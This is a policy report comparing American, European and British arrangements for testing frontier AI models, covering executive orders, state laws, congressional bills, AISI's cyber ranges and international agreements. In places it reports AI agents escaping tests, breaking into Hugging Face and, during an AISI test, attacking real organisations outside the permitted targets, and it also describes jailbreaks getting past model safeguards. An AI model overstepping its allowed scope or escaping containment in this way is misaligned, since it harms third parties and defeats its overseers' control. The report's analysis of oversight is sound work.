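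CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. That is very little for a body that is supposed to test every leading American model. Some people told the AP that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more money and influence. Others feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry. Outsiders have no good way to tell which is happening as long as CAISI publishes nothing.

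The Federation of American Scientists warns that if the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, nobody with the right expertise could catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, independently assess the evaluation standards. The centres already have secure facilities and staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

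The government could publish criteria with little downside, because describing the kinds of organisation that qualify need not reveal anything about the classified benchmark. The outside assessors are a less complete solution, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them and already funds several of them. They would be independent of the companies, but not of the agency whose work they were checking.

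### Is the review really voluntary?

The administration argues that cooperation produces better security than regulation, and at less cost to American companies. The order's opening section says the United States leads in AI because it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump gave a similar reason for refusing to sign the May draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

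According to Gizmodo, Trump's adviser David Sacks had told him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory. IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump argued for self-regulation again at a meeting with technology leaders on 29 September. By then, several companies had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

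CAISI's record gives this argument some support. It has tested unreleased models, some of them without safeguards, while it is doubtful that the EU's legal powers give it the right to do the same. Companies may well show more to a government that cannot fine them for what it finds.

The drawback is that a company can stay out. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the criteria for covered models could also be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order brings no new money, and that a federal store of sensitive information about models would attract attackers.

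In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. He notes that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government.

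OpenAI said it had limited the launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. Conner concludes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that Congress has authorised none of this.

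Some people on the right agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, argued in *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) that the order had in effect created an involuntary approval system.

The evidence for this view is suggestive but thin. Both events took place before the framework existed, and OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks. Conner also has to infer that OpenAI complied because it feared the treatment Anthropic had received. That inference is reasonable, because Altman's message shows that the company would not have chosen a limited launch, and a request is harder to refuse when the government has just shown that it can take a competitor's product away.

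If this is licensing, it lacks the features that usually protect applicants. Unlike a company applying for an ordinary licence, a developer in the American review cannot read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date or appeal against a refusal. Conner worries that the secrecy would also allow favouritism. He gives the hypothetical example of an administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the same status to the Democrats.

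Conner thinks the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant the power to impose such restrictions by law, with conditions including mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule them.

### What California and New York require

Two states have laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

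Those developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, how they secure their models' weights and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not require them to use outside evaluators, so a developer that did all its own testing could comply by saying so.

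SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. It is unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers such models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state therefore learns something about models that may never go on sale, although the companies write the summaries themselves.

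Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is fairly narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, though a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face might not have qualified under either category.

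New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators that brought it close to California's law. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

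Neither law gives the state routine access to a model or inspection powers equivalent to the European Commission's. Officials receive documents and incident reports, and a state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the rules. The maximum penalties are much smaller than the EU's. California's is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

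The state laws can still help testers elsewhere. AISI or the AI Office can read in a published framework what a developer has promised to do, and anyone can compare that promise with what the developer later reports. California's rules on outside evaluators also create a record of which developers used such evaluators, which neither Executive Order 14409 nor CAISI's agreements do.

### The attempt to override state laws

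The Trump administration has tried to prevent states from regulating AI development. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that tied states' federal broadband funding to whether they enforced AI laws the administration considered onerous.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for AI legislation. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), the proposed federal law would override state rules on AI development and prevent states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. States would keep their general police powers, their zoning laws and control over their own use of AI.

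A law on those terms would probably override most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both regulate how companies develop models. The December order cannot do that by itself. A president can withhold some funds or send lawyers to challenge a state law, but only Congress or a court can override it.

Pre-empting the state laws without a federal law to replace them would remove the only binding US rules written specifically for frontier developers. The two states' rules are so far similar enough that a developer could comply with both using much the same documents, though supporters of pre-emption have a fair point that 50 different sets of rules would be costly.

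### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, contrary to what the White House asked for in March.

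Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding on safety standards. The revised version would establish the regulator and its evaluations but would not set binding federal standards for developers. The law would give the regulator few criteria for deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to block, so the decision would depend largely on the regulator's own judgment.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model. Executive Order 14409 says it does not authorise such preclearance, but an act of Congress would take precedence over the order. The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release.

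The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would provide the deepest access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could presumably see training records and internal systems as well as the finished model, and could learn of a problem long before a 30-day review would begin. The draft would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm third parties, as in the Hugging Face breach, and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and at the current pace of releases, several generations of models would come out before then.

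All three proposals would give the main role to a civilian department but would not necessarily exclude the NSA, which would still have the classified benchmark and the staff to run it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves medicines, but still creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A new regulator could adopt that test rather than develop its own.

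Democrats won both houses in November and take control when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. To become law, a bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. He might accept some federal rules if they pre-empted state laws, but the sponsors of the current proposals have so far chosen to keep those laws.

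Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's consent, and the law firm WilmerHale expects them to do both (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). The committees could demand the unpublished framework, the list of trusted partners and an explanation of why CAISI stopped publishing its reports. The administration could resist in court, as earlier administrations have, and would have a stronger case for withholding the classified benchmark than the framework.

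## How does Britain test models without a legal right to see them?

AISI sees unreleased models because their developers agree to show them. The arrangement dates from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Earlier that year the government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

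Developers agreed at Bletchley to submit new models to the institute, according to a May 2024 statement by the chair of the Commons science committee, carried by WiredGov. They did not agree to any penalty for failing to do so.

### What AISI does with a model

AISI is a research organisation inside government, with about eight times CAISI's budget. Its job is to gather evidence about the risks of AI and inform government decisions, according to a written answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also examines the safeguards on companies' models and suggests improvements. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, roughly one a month since it was founded.

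AISI can run a cyber test through a connection to the model, without having a copy of it. Software gives the model a task, then carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results until the model succeeds or uses up its budget. The developer's main decisions are which version to connect and which protections to remove. Commercial models often run alongside classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. OpenAI has described a test in which AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure what the model could do without them.

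AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester hides a piece of text in a computer system and the model has to break in to find it. AISI grades these tasks from "technical non-expert" to "expert" and usually gives a model five or ten attempts. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But each task tests only one skill, and a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks like The Last Ones.

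AISI doesn't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In its internal cyber evaluations in 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones. AISI found a narrower gap in later tests of models up to February 2026, but warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If every American developer stopped cooperating, AISI could still learn from open models roughly what the closed ones had been able to do some months earlier. It could also test publicly sold products with their safeguards on, but it would lose the chance to warn anyone before a release.

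### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, shows what the institute can do when a developer cooperates fully. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes it as a company network whose designers had modelled the likely threats and put the design through a security review. The range tested whether a model could, by itself, find and exploit a way in that nobody had planted. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design.

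AISI tested three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. The results below come from Constantin's account of the technical report.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If its true success rate were below about 78%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty, so even this small sample is strong evidence of a high success rate. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is slightly weaker evidence because it leaves out runs that did not finish.

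Besides applying known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired tools when needed. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. It is also the hardest behaviour to plan a defence against, because defenders can't prepare for a tool that doesn't exist yet.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once a model passes a test every time, the test can show how much better the next model is only by its speed and cost. A range like this takes months to build, so AISI has to start on each one before it knows how capable the models tested on it will be.

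*When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article about using frontier models for cyber defence, warns that tests in synthetic environments, such as simulated networks, give only a limited understanding of real-world use. The results also don't show how much of this ability an ordinary customer could use with the safeguards on.

The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). When an AISI finding has an effect in Britain, it is usually because the government warns the people who might be attacked.

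OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own threshold, and AISI said its results supported that rating. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, AISI could have published its objections, but the company could still have launched it.

### What Britain gains by asking

Supporters of the voluntary system say that it is faster than regulation, that developers trust it, and that it gets AISI deeper access than a regulator would.

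The Zero Energy dates support the claim about speed. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model around 18 November. The twelve runs took a median of 15.4 hours, too long to fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. The European Commission, by contrast, has to adopt a formal decision before it can examine a model.

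But AISI could work this fast only because it had already built the range. Four days would not have been enough to design a test for a new kind of risk. The public also waited longer than the developer's customers, because AISI did not publish its results until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

The argument about trust is that developers show more to a technical body than to a regulator. *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, a paper from the former prime minister's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, proposes making AISI an independent body at arm's length from ministers. It would give AISI no regulatory powers, arguing that these would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

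A minister told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. "Engaged with" could mean anything from a full evaluation to a conversation. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024, within months of the Bletchley agreement, MPs were worried by press reports that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models. The loss of early access in September 2026 showed that trust between AISI and the companies is not enough if the companies' own government objects.

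The evidence is strongest on depth of access. AISI has tested unreleased models with their safeguards off, while it is doubtful whether the EU has the right to test any model before release. Once a model is on the European market, the Commission's inspection powers go further than AISI's access, at least on paper.

This kind of access carries risks. In the test of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI described, AI agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI also gave the agents a live internet connection so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations. Investigators identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. A model with internet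 access and no safeguards is about the most dangerous thing a tester can run, and AISI's containment was not good enough for it.

Britain's access may be good for reasons other than being voluntary. AISI has been testing models for three years, has a large budget and can call on the NCSC. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. A British institute with the same staff and a legal right of access might do just as well, or companies might start dealing with it through lawyers and stop sharing early versions of their models. No country has yet tried that combination for long enough to show which would happen.

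### The law that ministers promised

The Sunak government did not want a law at first. Its March 2023 white paper asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI within their own fields. To test new models, the government later relied on the agreement developers made at Bletchley that November. In May 2024 the Commons science committee called on the next government to name publicly any developer that failed to submit its models for testing before release. It also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed.

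Labour won the election that July on a manifesto promising binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the commitment more cautiously. The Tony Blair Institute recommended a narrow bill on frontier safety. It wanted technical details, such as thresholds and the terms of model access, to be decided later because it thought the technology was changing too fast to fix them in an act of Parliament.

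More than two years later, Britain has no such law. In April 2026 Narayan restated the view that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic tool, which a health regulator can assess where doctors use it. It suits frontier models less well, because no single regulator is responsible for a model that can both write legal letters and break into networks.

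The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was considering in 2026, would bring data centres under security rules. This could make the buildings that house AI models safer, but it wouldn't reveal what the models can do.

Pressure for stronger measures grew during the year. In a Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer wanted AI principles put into statute and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that had called the government's approach "chronically insufficient". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the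 Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused", with no single body coordinating it. That inquiry was mostly about how organisations use AI on people, for example to profile prisoners, but it also concluded that too little responsibility falls on the companies that build the systems.

On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

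### *Guardrails for growth*

Byrne's committee opened its inquiry three weeks later. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). It put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and asked the companies how they work with AISI. AISI and senior officials gave evidence last.

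*Guardrails for growth*, by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, followed on 18 November. The committee, which has seven Labour members out of eleven, called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted to protect its voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. But it found that cooperation alone does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model. It identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, four of which bear directly on testing, and made recommendations on all ten.

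One gap is that AISI has no statutory power to access models. A developer breaks no British law if it refuses AISI access or offers only a single day with a heavily restricted version. A second gap is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Developers publish their own test results, and AISI can check them only with the developer's permission.

The committee also criticised the lack of safety evidence before release. If developers had a duty to provide it, they would have to show that a model was safe enough, whereas now AISI has to find the danger in whatever time it gets. No authority has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

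A right of access would let AISI see every model early, but without a power to stop releases it would still have to rely on persuasion afterwards. If it had that power but no right of access, officials would have to decide on the basis of the company's own evidence. The committee also wanted controls on training and on the use of models inside companies, which matter because a model can cause harm before it is offered to anyone outside, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's escaped agents did.

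The committee did not think testing powers would be enough. It suggested Britain may need five approaches at once, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and a global convention. It is taking further evidence on the convention. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how old and new laws would work together.

The committee was clear that the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, should decide how much risk is acceptable. That would be compatible with the Tony Blair Institute's advice to keep AISI out of regulation, because AISI could go on testing while a separate authority used its findings to allow or block a release. This separation would only partly address the worry about trust, though. Developers would soon learn that the authority was using AISI's results, and an unwelcome finding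 would harm them just as much whichever body blocked the release.

Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so this reply would be due in mid-January 2027. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already rejected one of the committee's central ideas. He said on 6 December that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

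## What have the three governments already agreed and tested together?

The three governments have joined several arrangements on AI since 2022, but most only record what the participants intend to do. Neither Britain nor the EU has an agreement with the United States that guarantees access to unreleased American models. Britain and the United States have worked together most closely, and their institutes published two joint evaluations in late 2024.

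| Arrangement | Taking part | Legally binding? | Gives access to a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum on AI safety, 2024 | UK, US | No | No | In place on paper; no known joint report since 2024 |
| Tech Prosperity Deal, 2025 | UK, US | No | No | Reportedly suspended in December 2025; unclear since |
| Trade and Technology Council's AI roadmap, 2022 | EU, US | No | No | Apparently dormant |
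| Agreement between AISI and the AI Office | – | – | – | None known |
| International network of institutes, 2024 | UK, US, EU | No | No | Active under a new name |
| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | UK, US, EU | No | No | First company reports in April 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | UK, US, EU | Only after ratification | No | Signed by all three |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | UK | No | No | Open to new signatories |

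### The agreement between the UK and US institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023. On 1 April 2024 they agreed a memorandum of understanding, which records governments' plans, usually without creating legal duties. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its terms. The institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including common methods and infrastructure. They also planned to do research together, explore exchanging staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

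That was a modest target, because the institutes could have tested a public model without any developer's help. They went further and tested two models before release.

They also agreed to share information across all their work, as far as national laws and contracts allow. The limit on contracts could matter a good deal because each institute sees unreleased models under its own agreement with the developer, and the memorandum does not override an agreement that keeps results confidential. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* was more optimistic, saying the institutes would "work seamlessly with each other".

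By June 2024, AISI had tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the US institute, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online forum post. The post argues that AISI probably had only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. It contrasts this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn down its safety filters.

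Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of what AISI could do. But if the post is right, the findings the US institute received had the same gaps as AISI's test. Sharing results saves a second institute from repeating the work, but it doesn't give the first institute deeper access.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes next tested an upgraded version of the same model, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* both call this a joint evaluation. However, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two teams ran "separate but complementary tests" and published the results side by side.

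The tests covered the model's abilities in biology, cyber and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The institutes published only the US results for biology. In those tests, the US institute gave the model bioinformatics tools, which are programs for analysing genetic and protein data. This was a form of elicitation, because with such tools a model may manage research tasks it could not do from memory.

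To test the safeguards, the US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Most of them worked. The US team developed a language model to grade the answers, according to the technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An automated grader can grade far more answers than people can, but any mistakes it makes affect the results.

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, found "significant shortcomings" in both the biology and the safeguard results. The safeguard result is a fair cause for concern, since anyone could have found the same jailbreaks. It is less clear what a real attacker would have achieved, because the US institute tested the safeguards built into the model, and a developer can add separate filters.

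US AISI and UK AISI ran their second joint test on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. They assessed its abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development. This time the report did not list safeguards as a separate subject. AISI's part of the software work tested o1 as an agent, so the model had to carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports the main American cyber result. The US institute tested o1 on 40 publicly available challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, and the best of the other models solved 35%. The difference is four challenges, which is only modest evidence that o1 was better at hacking.

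The public learned about both sets of findings from the institutes. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) records that both governments had tested "a version of the o1 model" but leaves out their results. The phrase "a version" also leaves open the possibility that the model the institutes tested differed from the one customers received.

NIST says the institutes tested Claude over "a limited period". The results came out on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. That was too late to warn the public before the launch, but the results could still inform customers and officials.

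No comparable joint report appears to have followed. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described working with both institutes, largely in private, to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. In 2026 AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-6 models by itself, while CAISI, the renamed US institute, stopped publishing its safety reports. The two may still exchange findings privately, but outsiders can no longer compare their results as they could in 2024.

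### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed a second memorandum, the Tech Prosperity Deal, at Chequers on 18 September 2025. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* contains the full text, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. Most of the AI section concerns research programmes, computing power and exports. One item commits the two governments to advancing the partnership between CAISI and AISI by working on best practices in measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff.

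The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The change of focus is clearer than the added strength. The 2024 memorandum planned a shared approach to evaluations and at least one joint test, and the 2025 deal includes neither. The deal's AI section refers to "secure AI innovation" and does not use the word "safety".

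The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Either can leave by giving written notice. The deal takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a broader trade agreement between the two countries. In December 2025 the press reported that the US had suspended the technology deal because of wider trade disputes, and its status since then is unclear.

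A suspension need not stop the institutes from working together. The deal does not affect existing agreements, so the 2024 memorandum should still stand. But their cooperation now partly depends on negotiations in which neither institute takes part.

The memorandum also did little to protect AISI in September 2026, when Washington told American developers to stop sharing unreleased models with it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, attributes the restoration of access in October to lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. The published terms of the two agreements do not promise AISI access to any model, so Washington did not break them. The 2024 memorandum would have allowed, but did not require, CAISI to share its own results with AISI during those weeks, subject to CAISI's contracts with developers.

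That same month, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. He gave no further detail, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). The partnership could cover early access for defenders such as power companies and banks, testing access for AISI, or neither.

### The EU and the United States

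The EU and the United States once had a more ambitious plan to cooperate on AI than they do now. In 2021 they set up the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for ministers and officials. In December 2022 it published a joint roadmap on evaluating AI and managing its risks. The two sides planned to agree on common terms, cooperate on technical standards and monitor AI risks together.

The work on terms produced the clearest result. The Council published agreed definitions of 65 AI terms in May 2023 and a revised list in April 2024. Shared definitions can be useful even when laws differ, because terms such as "grey-box access" are used in conflicting ways. But neither side had to use the Council's definitions in its laws, and agreeing on how to define a risk does not establish how to test for it.

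At the Council's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the AI Office and the US institute agreed to start a dialogue and exchange scientific information on subjects such as benchmarks and potential risks. They did not agree to test models together or to give each other access to them.

The Council held no further ministerial meetings before President Biden left office in January 2025, and the Trump administration does not appear to have revived it. The Council became inactive before the AI Office had any enforcement experience to share, which was unfortunate for anyone who wanted common methods.

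The EU and the US have published nothing like the UK–US tests of 2024. To compare its assessment of a model with CAISI's, the AI Office would have to rely on informal contact or on what the developer chose to disclose.

### Britain and the EU

AISI and the AI Office do not appear to have any formal agreement with each other. The legally binding trade agreement that Britain and the EU made after Brexit provides for them to exchange information on regulating digital trade, including emerging technologies. This could support discussions between officials, but it does not provide for joint testing or sharing models.

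An agreement could let the AI Office use AISI's cyber ranges during an inspection, for example, and save it months of building its own.

AISI might have good reason to refuse to share test results with the Commission, because the Commission can fine the developers whose goodwill AISI depends on. A company that thought AISI's findings could end up in a European enforcement case might give AISI less time with its next model or a more restricted version. Sharing test methods would carry less of this risk, because a method reveals nothing about a particular company's model.

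### The international network

The UK, US and EU all belong to a network of institutes that grew out of the AI summits. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the EU and ten countries endorsed the statement behind the network, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

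The network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members differed slightly from the earlier group, since Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy were not members in their own right. The European Commission represents the EU in the network, so the AI Office and AISI meet through it, though they have no agreement with each other.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain and the United States have also dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The network's new name describes its work fairly well, since its members mainly compare ways of measuring what models can do. They have run several joint testing exercises, the first on an open model.

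Members keep their own laws and make their own decisions, and the network has no power to obtain models for them. If a developer gives AISI an unreleased model, the other members gain no right to see it. This limits what the network can do about the newest models, but it may also explain why a regulator, a research institute and an American standards body can all take part.

### The G7 framework and the Council of Europe convention

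Britain and the United States belong to the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, and the EU takes part in its meetings. In 2023 the group started the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting framework based on that code.

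Companies answer a common set of questions, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD has published the answers since April 2025. A company can therefore write one account for all the governments instead of one for each. However, nobody outside the company has to check that account, and taking part gives no government a right to examine a model.

All three also signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the only one of the wider arrangements that can create legal duties, because it is a treaty and binds those that ratify it. It requires them to have ways of assessing the risks of AI systems but does not create a shared system for testing frontier models.

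### The Paris Call

The most recent attempt at a common approach was a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. About 50 people joined by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

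Official sources differ on whether Britain signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the declaration, lists six countries, not including Britain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that Burnham joined the meeting but does not mention a signature.

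Britain probably did sign, and the simplest explanation for the difference is that it signed after Canada published its list. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was still open to new endorsements and its text was being updated. The EU is on neither list, although three of its members, Finland, France and the Netherlands, are on both.

The wording differs slightly between versions. The Canadian text calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own version, adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch version. Developers already publish plenty about themselves, so the addition is useful if it leads someone to check what they publish.

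The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. If they do this, readers could compare AISI's report on a model with another institute's without first working out how each set up its tests. The declaration gives the international network a role in this work.

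Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut models down, including during training and internal use. For models used only inside a company, this goes beyond what the EU's AI Act clearly requires. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including people who work at AI companies.

The promise on testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". AISI already has such arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the declaration gives it nothing more. An institute without an arrangement can't use the declaration to demand one.

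Another clause commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". The AI Act already imposes binding duties on frontier developers in France, Finland and the Netherlands. Britain has no authority with equivalent rules, so the clause requires little of developers there until Parliament passes a law. The signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

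The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak, Stanciuc reports. It sets no common limits on risk and no penalty for companies that ignore it. The absence of the United States is probably a greater weakness, since most of the models Britain and the EU want to test are American. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it even though their government did not, so American companies are willing to accept at least loose commitments abroad.

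Britain's signature is a change from February 2025, when Britain and the United States declined to sign a different Paris declaration on AI, which the EU signed. The minister Fiona Twycross later wrote to a fellow peer that Britain agreed with much of that declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance (Twycross (2025)).

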